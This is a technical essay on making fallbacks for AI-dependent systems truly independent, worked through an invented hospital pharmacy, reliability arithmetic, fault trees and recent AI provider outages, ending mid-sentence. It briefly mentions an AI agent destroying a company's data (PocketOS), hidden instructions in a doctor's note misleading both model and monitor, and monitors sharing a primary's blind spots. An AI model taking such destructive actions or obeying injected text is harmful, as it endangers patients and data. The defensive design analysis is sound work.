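# Designing fallbacks for AI-dependent systems that survive the failure they are meant to cover

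## What a fallback is and what independence means

Organisations that give a task to an AI system usually keep a fallback for when it fails. The fallback may be a second model, a program that checks the first model's output, an agent that repairs the service, a copy of the data, or a person who can do the work by hand. It is a form of redundancy, the long-standing engineering practice of having more than one way to perform a function. Aircraft carry duplicate flight controls, and data centres keep copies of their files in more than one building.

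Redundancy helps only if the second component still works after the first has stopped. Two power supplies plugged into one socket protect against a burnt-out supply but not against a dead socket. Reliability engineers call such linked breakdowns dependent failures, and Zio (2025) warns in a lecture that analysts who leave them out will grossly underestimate the risk. A fallback for an AI model can share a provider, a training history or a set of passwords with it, and a problem with any of these can make both fail.

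### A hospital pharmacy

The example throughout is a hospital pharmacy whose design and numbers are invented. The pharmacy checks 4,000 prescriptions a day with a language model. The model compares each prescription with the patient's record and either clears it or holds it for a pharmacist if there is a problem, such as a wrong dose or an allergy. When the hospital's software cannot reach this model, it sends the prescriptions to a second model from the same provider. A third model, of the same family as the first, reviews the outputs. A recovery agent can restart the service and roll it back to an earlier version. Backups of the records and settings sit in the same cloud account as the service.

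The first model is the *primary*, which does the work in normal operation. A *fallback* is whatever takes over, or whatever the hospital relies on, when the primary fails. The second model and the backups are fallbacks, and a pharmacist who checks prescriptions by hand would be another. The reviewing model is a *monitor*, which checks the primary's outputs or actions and can raise an alarm or block them. A *recovery agent* is an AI agent (a model that can run commands as well as write text) that diagnoses and repairs a failed system.

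*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Suppose someone types a wrong maximum dose into the reference table that the pharmacy's models use. That is a fault, and it lies dormant until a prescription for the drug arrives. The model then works with the wrong limit (an error) and clears an overdose (a failure). The second model uses the same table, so it has the same dormant fault, which nobody will see there while that model is idle. This failure doesn't trigger the switch to the second model, because the hospital's software switches only when it cannot reach the primary, and the primary is answering promptly.

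A *failure class* is a group of failures that reach components by the same route. Provider outages are one class, and wrong actions taken with valid credentials are another. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults more finely, using eight viewpoints that include whether a fault is natural or human-made and whether anyone intended it, and find 31 likely combinations. The route matters most when choosing a fallback because it determines what else the failure can reach. The *failure boundary* is the line around everything that one failure class can disable or corrupt. In the pharmacy, the boundary of a provider outage includes the primary and the second model, and also the monitor if the hospital reaches it through the same provider, but not the backups. The boundary of a wrong command issued with the cloud account's credentials can include the service and the backups, even while all three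 models keep running at the provider.

A *common-cause failure* is the failure of two or more components from one cause. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, similarly describes "multiple failures of components from shared root causes", but the field has never settled on one definition. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, collects several. A nuclear-industry definition requires the failed states to exist at the same time or within a short interval. A NASA guide allows any time during the mission. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 counts only concurrent failures that bring down the whole system. For the pharmacy, the sensible window is the time it takes to repair the primary, because if the second model fails before the first is repaired, the hospital has lost both.

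Some definitions also exclude cascades, in which the failure of one component overloads the next. Zio gives the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in the United States as a common-cause failure and the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America as a cascade. In the pharmacy, a cascade would occur if the primary model failed and all 4,000 daily prescriptions went to a working second model whose usage limit allows only a few hundred. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy (here, a higher limit), but the pharmacist loses both models either way, so the calculation that follows includes cascades.

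Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the most basic reason for the failure. The coupling factor is the property that exposes several components to that cause, such as the same software, staff, procedures or location. This split is useful to anyone who buys AI as a service. A hospital cannot prevent its provider's outages, but it can decide how many of its components depend on that provider.

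### The arithmetic of joint failure

Call the primary A and the second model B. The probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails given that A has failed)

The second factor is the *conditional failure probability*. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any two components, however they are linked. If the components are independent, A's failure makes no difference to B, and the second factor equals B's ordinary failure probability, but common-cause failures raise it above that value.

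Suppose that models A and B are each unavailable 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%. If B is down in 30% of the cases where A is down, both are down 0.3% of the time, which is thirty times as often, even though each model is as reliable as before. The pharmacy handles 1.46 million prescriptions a year. If they arrive evenly, the figures are as follows; the 10% row uses the beta-factor model explained below.

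| Assumption about the second model | Both models down | Prescriptions a year that neither model can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fails independently | 0.01% | 146 |
| Shares 10% of its failures with the primary | 0.108% | about 1,580 |
| Fails in 30% of the primary's failures | 0.3% | 4,380 |
| Always fails with the primary | 1% | 14,600 |

Even an accurate availability figure for the second model, B, gives only the overall probability that B fails. The hospital needs the probability that B fails given that A has failed, which can't be calculated from the availability figure alone.

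Reliability engineers often estimate the joint figure with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen describe as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It divides a component's failure rate into an independent part and a common part. Beta (β) is the common part as a share of the whole. One can also read it as the probability that a given failure of one component is a common-cause failure. For two components that each fail with probability p,

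P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the probability that a single event disables both components, and the second is the probability that each fails for its own reasons. With p = 1% and β = 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%. The total is 0.108%, about eleven times the 0.01% expected if the failures were independent, and the first term makes up more than nine tenths of it.

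This has a practical consequence for anyone tempted to add more copies. A third model with the same β would leave the first term where it is and shrink only the coincidence term, so the joint figure would fall from 0.108% to 0.100%. Halving β to 5% while keeping two models would bring it down to 0.059%. Rausand and Lundteigen show the same effect for safety equipment that stands idle between tests. With a failure rate λ and an interval τ between tests, the average probability that the equipment fails when needed is roughly

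- [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2 for two channels of which one must work
- [(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ/2 for three channels of which two must work

The common-cause term is the same in both. In this model, a common-cause failure always disables every channel, so no voting arrangement can help. This assumption is sometimes too pessimistic, since a real shared fault may spare one channel out of three.

Finding β is the hard part. Engineers take it from failure records where they have them, and otherwise from expert judgement or a checklist. The IEC 61508 checklist has 37 questions and produces values between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers (the computing units of a safety system) and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, produces values from about 0.1% when every factor is at its best to 30% when every factor is at its worst.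 It weights operating procedures most heavily, ahead of the separation of the equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the IEC checklist's questions are ambiguous, that its scores look arbitrary, and that improving one or two items leaves β unchanged.

The estimate is even less reliable for software. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) note that most models of common-cause failure rely on operational data, and they adapt the method to redundant software in digital control systems, where such data are scarce. The β of 10% in the pharmacy example is the top of the IEC range for a sensor. Two models from one family may have a far larger share of their failures in common. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* mentions a study of over 350 language models in which models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. That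 figure measures agreement between errors, so it is neither a β nor a conditional failure probability.

The formula is also unreliable when the components differ greatly. Fleming's model assumes identical channels. For unequal ones, Rausand and Lundteigen describe a workaround that uses the geometric mean of the failure rates, but they caution that it may give unrealistic results unless the rates are of the same order of magnitude. For example, if a simple rule-based program that fails 0.01% of the time backs up a model that fails 1% of the time, the geometric mean is 0.1%, and with β = 10% the formula gives a joint failure probability of 0.0101%. This is impossible because the two can't fail together more often than the program fails on its own. For a fallback that differs greatly from the primary, a designer should use the product rule and estimate the conditional failure probability directly.

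### Independent of which failure?

Whether a fallback is independent depends on the class of failure, so a single number can mislead. If a disk fails under the pharmacy's live database, the backups on other disks survive and the hospital restores its records. If someone mistakenly runs a delete command with credentials that cover the whole account, it can erase those same backups along with the database. The PocketOS deletion, in which an AI agent destroyed a company's data, was this kind of loss. A claim that a backup is independent is therefore incomplete unless it names the failure class.

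The same holds for the 30% in the arithmetic above. Suppose that the primary's 1% of downtime consists of 0.7% in which only that model is down and 0.3% in which the whole provider is down. The second model fails by chance 1% of the time when only the primary is down, but always fails when the provider is down. The joint failure probability is then 0.7% × 1% + 0.3% × 100%, or 0.307%, and the overall conditional failure probability is about 31%. The hospital would see a fallback that nearly always works when one model is down and never works when the provider is, rather than one that works seven times in ten. A test that switched off only the primary would not show how the fallback behaves when the provider is down. A designer should therefore ask for the conditional failure probability for each class of failure, multiply it by the downtime in that class, and only then add up the results.

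Avižienis and colleagues likewise speak of the coverage of fault tolerance "with respect to a class of faults". They note that aerospace specifications often list the types and numbers of faults that a system must tolerate, for example by staying in operation after one fault and reaching a safe state after a second. Engineers use such lists because they cannot reliably estimate the probability of every fault. The pharmacy cannot either, but a reviewer can verify a requirement that checks must continue when any one provider is lost, and that no prescription may leave unchecked when a second is lost.

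A fault found in one component is also evidence about the others. When the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, assesses a deficiency at a plant, it adjusts the probability of common-cause failure if the deficiency could have affected all the redundant components in the same group. The pharmacy should do the same. If staff find that the primary misreads a new abbreviation, they should assume that the second model and the monitor misread it too until someone has tested them on it. But this can be overdone. In a later report, the NRC describes the components in such groups as usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and cautions that uncertainties in the modelling can overstate the potential for joint failure. Two models of one family that run in different clouds very likely share misreadings, but a power cut in one cloud need not affect both.

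### Doing the work, noticing the error, undoing the damage

The components behind the primary have different jobs, and each job calls for its own kind of independence.

During an outage, the second model must do the primary's work, so it has to be reachable and have enough capacity. Its provider, network route, account and usage limits should therefore differ from the primary's. Its blind spots (the kinds of input it regularly gets wrong) matter less in this case. A copy of the primary hosted by another company would make many of the same mistakes and would still keep the pharmacy running at its usual standard. However, it would be useless as a fallback when the primary gives wrong answers.

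The monitor must notice the primary's errors, so its own mistakes need to fall on different prescriptions. If the primary gets 1% of its 4,000 daily checks wrong, it makes 40 mistakes a day. A monitor that misses 1% of those lets through two mistakes every five days, and one that misses 30% lets through twelve a day. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this ability, because a monitor that approved everything would be right on 3,960 of the 4,000 prescriptions and catch no mistakes. Sharing a provider does much less harm here, provided the system holds every prescription while the monitor is unreachable. The fictional hospital chose a monitor from the same model family as the primary, which is the coupling that matters most for a monitor. Gradient Institute points out that when such models fail together, the people in charge see several checks agree and take that as confirmation.

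The recovery path must undo the damage. Its backups must be older than the damage and out of reach of whatever caused it, which means separate credentials and preferably a separate account. The recovery agent must also run while the service is down and diagnose the fault correctly, because rolling the service back on a wrong diagnosis could do harm. Avižienis and colleagues call fault tolerance a recursive concept because the mechanisms that provide it need protection against the faults that might affect them. Their examples include checkers that check themselves and stable memory for recovery programs and data. In the pharmacy, the recovery agent's instructions and the last good version of the service would have to be stored where neither the primary nor the agent can overwrite them.

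## Listing the ways the system can fail and tracing what is shared

A fallback can be independent of one class of failure and useless against another, so the first step in judging it is to list the classes. The list does not need to include every individual fault. Preckshot wrote in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 procedure for the NRC, that postulating every software error is impossible and unnecessary, because many different errors can produce the same wrong output.

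The nine classes of failure below are a starting list for a system that depends on AI. The middle column lists the carrier, which is whatever spreads the failure from the primary to its fallback. The last column assumes that the hospital reaches all three models through one provider. The *control plane* is what staff and programs use to configure, start, stop and repair everything else.

| Failure class | What carries it to the fallback | What it reaches in the pharmacy |
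|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | A common provider, or a common cloud or network behind two providers | All three models |
| Overload | The primary's work, which moves to the fallback; a common usage limit | The second model, soon after the switch |
| Bad update or configuration | One settings file, prompt, dose table or release process | Both checking models, and the monitor if it uses the same table |
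| Silent fall in quality | A common model version or prompt; no signal to start the switch | The primary's answers, while the second model stays idle |
| Inputs that are hard for every model | Common training data or model family; the same gap in the patient's record | All three models |
| Hostile input | The same text, which goes to each component in turn | The primary and the monitor, for example through an instruction hidden in a doctor's note |
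| Wrong action with valid credentials | Permissions that extend to the fallback | The service, its settings and the backups |
| Loss of login or control plane | One login service or management console | The recovery agent and the staff, who can no longer restart or switch anything |
| Withdrawal by a supplier or an authority | One contract, licence, owner or jurisdiction | All three models, perhaps for good |

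The primary model keeps answering promptly when its quality falls silently, when it gets a hard input, or when a hostile input succeeds. The second model therefore never starts, and only the monitor can catch the mistake before it affects the patient.

### First pass: what each component needs in order to run

The designer lists what each component needs: a provider, a model, an account, credentials, a network route, data, and people to maintain it. Anything listed under more than one component is shared. In the pharmacy, one provider serves all three models, one dose table feeds them, and one cloud account holds both the service and its backups.

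What counts as one component is not always obvious. Preckshot divides a reactor's protection system into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures, including software errors, an analyst can credibly assume will not spread to other equipment. Separate power supplies and electrical isolation contain physical faults. Logical faults spread through data, so Preckshot's criteria for containing them include no shared memory, one-way communication, and checking all incoming data before use. If two blocks can still affect each other through their outputs, the analyst merges them into one.

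Preckshot also doubts that two programs on one computer are independent just because the operating system separates them, since their independence then depends on the operating system. The same doubt applies to the pharmacy's backups if only a permission setting protects them from the recovery agent. Until someone shows that the setting holds, the agent and the backups count as one block when the failure is a wrong action.

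The trace also has to go back far enough to reach shared sources. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies groups of AI reviewers that vote on risky actions. In one example, two reviewers use separate interfaces, and both must approve. If the trace stops at the interfaces, misleading both reviewers appears to take two faults, but it takes only one if both interfaces draw on the same database. The paper proves that finding another common source can lower this number or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so an unfinished trace can make the design look safer than it is, but never less safe. A hospital that buys its second model from another company should ask whether both companies rent the same data centres.

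### Second pass: what must work for the switch to happen

A working second model helps only if prescriptions reach it when the primary fails. Something must first detect the failure. A refused connection is easy to recognise, but a provider that accepts each request and answers ten minutes later may look healthy unless someone has set a time limit. A rule or a person must then decide to switch, and a rule cannot do this if it runs in the failed cloud. Finally, the software must send the prescriptions to the second model without using the failed gateway.

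The second model must be able to handle 4,000 prescriptions a day. It also needs current data, because a patient record copied last month won't include an allergy recorded last week. The hospital's key for the second model must still be valid, and an unused key can expire in March without anyone noticing until an outage in June. If the automatic switch fails, someone on duty must know how to switch models by hand and be able to log in while the login service is down.

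All of this adds a term to the arithmetic. Let s be the probability that the switch fails when the hospital needs it, and c the second model's conditional failure probability once the work has reached it. Then

P(no model can check) = P(A fails) × [s + (1 − s) × c]

If the primary is down 1% of the time, c = 1% and s = 5%, the result is about 0.06%. That is six times the 0.01% that two independent models would give with a perfect switch. A second model that never failed would only reduce the result to 0.05%.

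In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) found a similar floor in a system that takes a majority vote of three models. The models read saved web pages about nine chemicals, ten times each, to find the official hazard codes. The best model alone had an estimated failure probability between 0.05% and 3.6%, and the middle one between 8.2% and 12.6%. With a perfect voter, the estimate for the combined system was 3.5% to 6.1%. With a voter that failed 5% of the time, it rose to between 8.3% and 10.8%, little better than the middle model. The voter's failure rates are assumptions, and nine chemicals are a small sample. A voter also handles every case, so the system fails whenever the voter does, whereas the pharmacy's switch matters only while the primary is down.

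### A fault tree for the pharmacy

A fault tree brings the two passes together. It starts from one unwanted event and works down to the faults that could cause it. For the event "no model can check prescriptions", the pharmacy's tree is:

- No model can check prescriptions if **both** of these are true:
  - The primary is unavailable, for **any** of these reasons:
    - the provider is down (P)
    - the provider has locked the hospital's account (K)
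    - the hospital's internet link is down (N)
    - the primary alone is down (A)
  - The second model is unavailable, for **any** of these reasons:
    - P, K or N
    - the second model alone is down (B)
    - the switch fails (S)
    - the usage limit is too low for the full load (L)

A *cut set* is a group of faults that together cause the event at the top. It is minimal if removing any one fault would prevent the event. Taking one fault from each branch gives the candidate groups, and striking out every group that contains a smaller cut set leaves the minimal ones. For example, {P, B} drops out because P alone stops both models. Six minimal cut sets remain: {P}, {K}, {N}, {A, B}, {A, S} and {A, L}.

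A cut set with one member is a shared dependency, and improving the second model does not protect against it. With the downtimes from the earlier example, {P} contributes 0.3% downtime and {A, B} only 0.007% (0.7% × 1%). If the switch fails one time in twenty, {A, S} contributes 0.035%, five times as much as {A, B}.

If the usage limit allows only a few hundred prescriptions a day, L is always true. {A, L} then shrinks to {A}, and the hospital has no fallback for a full day's work.

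Each unwanted event needs its own fault tree. An overdose gets through if both the primary and the monitor pass it. One wrong entry in a dose table they share can cause this alone, and so can a hidden instruction or an abbreviation that the whole model family misreads. The second model does not appear in this tree because nothing has triggered the switch to it. For the loss of patient records, a single delete command with the account's credentials is a cut set.

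He and Yu define a measure for groups of reviewers that is closely related to the smallest cut set. It is the fewest faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. Suppose the pharmacy cleared a prescription once three of five reviewing models approved it, and three of the five used the same dose table. The measure would be one, because a single fault in the table would reach all three. Adding two more reviewers while still requiring three approvals could not raise it, because the original three could still approve a prescription on their own. To raise it, the hospital would have to give some reviewers a separate source or change the voting rule.

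He and Yu also compare two ways of varying a group of three reviewers when two approvals suffice. Three different models that read one corrupted source score one, while three copies of a single model that read separate sources can score two. The second score depends on leaving defects in the model itself off the list of faults. If the trace is complete, the score is a cautious minimum, because a reviewer that a fault can reach may still notice it and vote correctly. He and Yu support their findings with proofs and with simulations that use programmed fault paths, neither of which can measure how often such faults occur.

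### How the nuclear industry judges diversity

The tree treats A and B as separate faults, and someone has to justify that. Nuclear regulators faced this problem when reactor protection systems began to use software. With analogue equipment, engineers could usually assume that a common failure would come from a slow process such as corrosion. They could no longer assume this with software, because every channel can contain the same design error.

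In Preckshot's method, the analyst divides the system into blocks and decides which are diverse enough to count as different. The analyst then supposes that all blocks of one kind fail at once, producing whichever credible outputs would do the most harm, and checks whether the rest of the plant can still keep the accident within set limits. This is repeated for every kind of block. The method transfers well to language models because it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the joint failure is. The pharmacy would suppose that every model of the family clears every prescription for a day, and ask what would still stop an overdose.

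Preckshot uses six kinds of diversity to decide which blocks are different, and ranks the criteria within each kind. The last two columns below apply them to the pharmacy.

| Kind | Strongest form in Preckshot's ranking | Counterpart in the pharmacy | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | A rule-based dose checker beside the language model | Yes |
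| Signal | Different quantities, sensed by different physical effects | The patient's weight from the ward's scales as well as from the record | Yes |
| Functional | Different underlying mechanisms | A cap on the dose that the dispensing machine can release | Yes |
| Equipment | Different makers of fundamentally different designs | Different data centres, chips and networks | For outages, but not for misreadings |
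| Human | A different company | A different model developer | Partly, since developers may train on much of the same text |
| Software | Different algorithms, logic and architecture | A different model | Only if measurements support it |

Preckshot warned that different manufacturers do not guarantee diversity, because two suppliers may relabel and sell the same circuit board. Two AI services may likewise resell one model. Even distinct models can share errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and warns that counting providers or model families may overstate diversity. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) also argues for measuring diversity instead of assuming it.

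Preckshot ranks a change of programming language last among the software criteria, and a recent test of programs written by language models fits that ranking. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a score of 0 means that failures overlap as much as independence predicts, and higher scores mean more overlap. Python programs scored 2.34 with one another and still 1.88 with Java programs. The least similar pair of models scored 0.80 and the most similar 2.40. Choosing a different model therefore made a large difference in some cases, but even the best pair did not fail independently.

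Two of Preckshot's cautions about diversity apply directly to AI. The first is that diverse components still need to be independent. A rule-based checker and a language model that run under the same account will both stop if that account is locked. The second is that a diverse component can still be of poor quality. An organisation with little experience of reactor protection may produce a fresh design with many basic errors, and a weak second model may differ from the primary mainly by being wrong more often.

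The NRC still reviews digital systems for common-cause failure from latent design defects, the subject of the May 2024 revision of its *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity*. A separate NRC report helps engineers choose a diversity strategy, but only after an analysis like Preckshot's has shown that they need one. A hospital should likewise find its shared dependencies before it pays for a second supplier.

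### What the IEC checklist can score

The checklist in IEC 61508 serves to set β, the share of failures that components have in common. In the first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2000), each protective measure earns points in two columns, X and Y. The X points are for protection that frequent self-testing makes more effective. For a logic unit, channels that use different electrical technologies earn 7 points, and maintenance by different people at different times earns 2.5. The total, S = X + Y, gives β:

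| Points scored | β for a logic unit | β for a sensor or valve |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| At least 120 | 0.5% | 1% |

For failures that self-tests can detect, the score becomes X(Z + 1) + Y, where Z rises to 2 for a logic unit whose self-tests cover at least 99% of its faults and run more than once a minute. In one of IEC's examples, two channels of the same technology have X = 21 and Y = 23.5. Their score of 44.5 gives a β of 5%, but good self-testing raises the score to 86.5 and lowers β to 1%. Two diverse channels with poor self-testing get 2%. Fast detection can earn more credit than diversity because a common cause often affects one channel first. After a cooling fan fails, for example, the second channel may overheat tens of minutes later than the first. IEC allows the credit only if the system reaches a safe state, or staff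 repair the channel, in time.

The same reasoning applies to bad updates. If the hospital updates the primary on Monday and the second model a week later, and checks the primary's work in between, it can catch an error while the second model is still unaffected. The checklist's questions about investigating every failure and looking for the same cause in similar items also apply. But its largest entry, 20 points for tests against heat, vibration and other environmental stresses, is irrelevant to whether two models misread an abbreviation.

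IEC restricts the method to hardware because it did not consider it feasible to model software failures. Even for hardware, it knew of no data for calibrating the tables, so the points are based on engineering judgement. The later edition (IEC, 2010) keeps the restriction to hardware.

Field data suggest that such judgements can be too optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It proposed β values of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and transmitters, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. All the proposed values exceed 10%, the maximum in IEC's table for such equipment. Results also varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, so even a sound average may be misleading for a particular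 site.

To set a β for shared training data in the same way, an engineer would need a long record of the primary's errors that shows which ones the fallback also made. The pharmacy has no such record. Tunctürk and colleagues (November 2026) include a beta factor in their three-model system but do not estimate it. They vary it from 0 to 1, which raises the upper end of the system's failure probability only from 6.1% to 7.1% when the voter is perfect.

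That small effect should not reassure the hospital, because Tunctürk and colleagues define the shared part as a fraction of the best model's failures, and their best model hardly ever failed. Their formula has no term for a cause that affects only the two weaker models, although those two can outvote the best one. Until the hospital has measured how often its own models fail together, it is safer to follow Preckshot and assume that they do wherever a carrier exists.

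### Questions to put to any proposed fallback

1. Which failure classes should this fallback cover, and which does it leave uncovered?
2. For each class, what could carry the failure from the primary to the fallback?
3. Who supplies the fallback's model, cloud, network and login service, and on whom do those suppliers depend?
4. Do the primary and the fallback have a developer, base model or prompt in common? What measurements show that they fail on different inputs?
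5. Which records and reference tables do both use, and who would notice an error in them?
6. Could one set of credentials stop, alter or delete both?
7. What starts the switch? Would it start if the primary gave wrong answers promptly?
8. Where do the alarm, the switching rule and the routing software run?
9. Can the fallback carry the full load, and for how long?
10. How old will its data be when it takes over?
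11. Who on duty can complete the switch by hand, and can they log in during the outage?
12. Do updates reach the primary and the fallback on different days, with a check in between?
13. Could one company or authority withdraw both?
14. Which minimal cut sets have a single member, and who has agreed to accept each one that remains?
15. If all components of one kind failed together in the most harmful way, what would still prevent the harm?
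16. Which of the reliability figures come from records or tests, and which from judgement?

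## When the model provider, the cloud or the contract fails

In the pharmacy's fault tree, a provider outage or a locked account stops every model at once. The usual remedy is to buy the second model from another company. Suppose the hospital does this, and each provider is available 99.5% of the time, or down for 43.8 hours a year. Real services have similar uptime. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT over 90 days, and Anthropic reported 99.4% for its Claude website.

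How much the second provider helps depends almost entirely on how much of the first one's downtime it shares. The shared-downtime rows below leave out about ten minutes a year when both providers are down by coincidence.

| Share of the first provider's downtime that also stops the second | Both down, per year | Prescriptions that no model can check |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 13 minutes | about 37 |
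| 5% | 2.2 hours | 365 |
| 20% | 8.8 hours | 1,460 |
| All of it | 43.8 hours | 7,300 |

At 20%, the second contract still covers the hospital for 35 of the 43.8 hours, so it may well be worth its price. But the remaining gap is forty times as long as it would be if the two providers failed independently, and a more reliable second provider would barely shorten it, as with any shared dependency.

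The share is hard to estimate from experience. A designer can compare two providers' incident histories and add up the overlaps, but a year contains few long outages, so one shared outage of three hours moves the estimate from zero to 7%. It therefore helps to know what the two services have in common as well as how often they have failed together.

### What two models can share

Two models from one provider share much of the same infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) traced an incident on 2 June 2026 to a configuration change that made an internal service open so many connections to a shared system that other services ran short of capacity. For about two and a quarter hours, ChatGPT users had trouble logging in, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) rejected requests, and the API that other companies' software uses to reach the models slowed down or failed. In another incident, OpenAI found that a configuration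 update didn't match the running version of an internal service, which made authentication fail, disrupting ChatGPT, the API and Codex. A second OpenAI model would have been a poor fallback in either case, because the faults were in services that requests pass through before they reach a model.

A second model from the same provider can help when one model is short of capacity. On 4 March 2026, according to OpenAI, a scheduling system carried out a large batch of queued actions at once, which cut the capacity available to several models for about 30 minutes. Some models had higher error rates than others, so switching to another OpenAI model might have helped.

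Providers also depend on other companies. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance system at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers wrongly removed network routes. OpenAI shifted traffic away from the affected region, and service began to recover after three and a half hours. Then the infrastructure provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service) started dropping legitimate traffic, causing a second wave of failures. The incident lasted nearly seven hours.

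Two rival AI providers can depend on the same supplier. Cloudflare runs a network that stands between many websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and speeding up delivery. On 18 November 2025, a fault there disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, along with many unrelated sites. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem, a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file used to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare's systems copied the file across the network, where it exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that handles traffic. Errors began at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

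A hospital with contracts at both AI companies could still have lost access to both, even though the fault did not affect the models themselves, because its requests had to cross the same network to reach them. Asking which cloud each model runs in would not have revealed this, so the hospital also has to ask what its requests pass through on the way. It should ask about the API specifically, because requests to a provider's website and its API can take different routes.

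### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages. Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Times below are in UTC. The start times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and the stated causes from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

| Service | Errors began | Incident closed | Cause the company gave |
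|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | 17:05 | An outage at its compute centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error |

OpenAI fixed the routing error at about 15:17 but later recorded a second period of errors. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* says OpenAI closed the incident at 16:15, but Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status entry, gives 16:55. All three services had problems at the same time for 34 minutes, counting only the routing error, or 93 minutes, counting OpenAI's whole incident. The outages were partial, so some requests got through. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID found no matching incident in Google's service history.

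ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare said its services were running normally. After initial suspicion of the large clouds, attention turned to Memphis. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI had apologised to Grok users and its "impacted compute partners", but the company did not name those partners.

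Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. Its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, said the company would use all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *Colossus 1* (2026), an entry in Epoch AI's directory of AI data centres, places the site in Memphis and lists Anthropic as its user. So two competing AI services shared a supplier, and both failed within minutes of each other on a day when that supplier reported an outage.

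That does not prove the outages shared a cause. Anthropic did not say whether its infrastructure issue was related to Memphis, and it also rents capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Status pages show its errors starting seven minutes before Grok's, but they are too imprecise to confirm that order. Nobody has reported that OpenAI uses the Memphis site. Xinhua and CircleID concluded that no common cause had been confirmed, and IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* noted the next day that none of the companies had published a detailed explanation.

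Three independent services, each down 0.5% of the time, would all be down together for about four seconds a year. At that rate, a 93-minute overlap would occur by coincidence about once in 1,400 years. If Claude and Grok always failed together and ChatGPT failed independently, it would occur about once in seven years. This rough calculation overstates the case against coincidence because outages tend to cluster in working hours, when traffic peaks and staff release changes, and because it treats partial outages as complete ones. Even so, a designer should not multiply the three downtimes together as if the services failed independently.

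The hospital can choose a second provider without knowing what happened in Memphis. Claude and Grok have a documented supplier in common, so the hospital should assume that they share some downtime until their makers show otherwise. Claude and ChatGPT are a better pair on this evidence because they have no documented link at that site, though they were also down together that morning.

### When the work moves to the survivor

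ChatGPT's errors began 80 minutes after Claude's. ITPro mentions speculation on social media that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which doesn't support that speculation, but users leaving a failed service can overload the alternatives.

If three providers of equal size each use 80% of their capacity and one fails, the other two can together absorb half of its work. If two fail, the third can absorb only an eighth of their combined work, so the fallback is most likely to be full when the most customers need it.

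Microsoft published a detailed account of such an overload after its Microsoft 365 office services failed on 12 November 2026. The company runs two gateway systems that carry traffic to these services, and each can take over work from the other. A Microsoft executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) called them "independent and heterogeneous". According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), an automatic system carried out a routine failover at 01:07 UTC, moving traffic for Teams, the chat and meeting service, to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, the email service.

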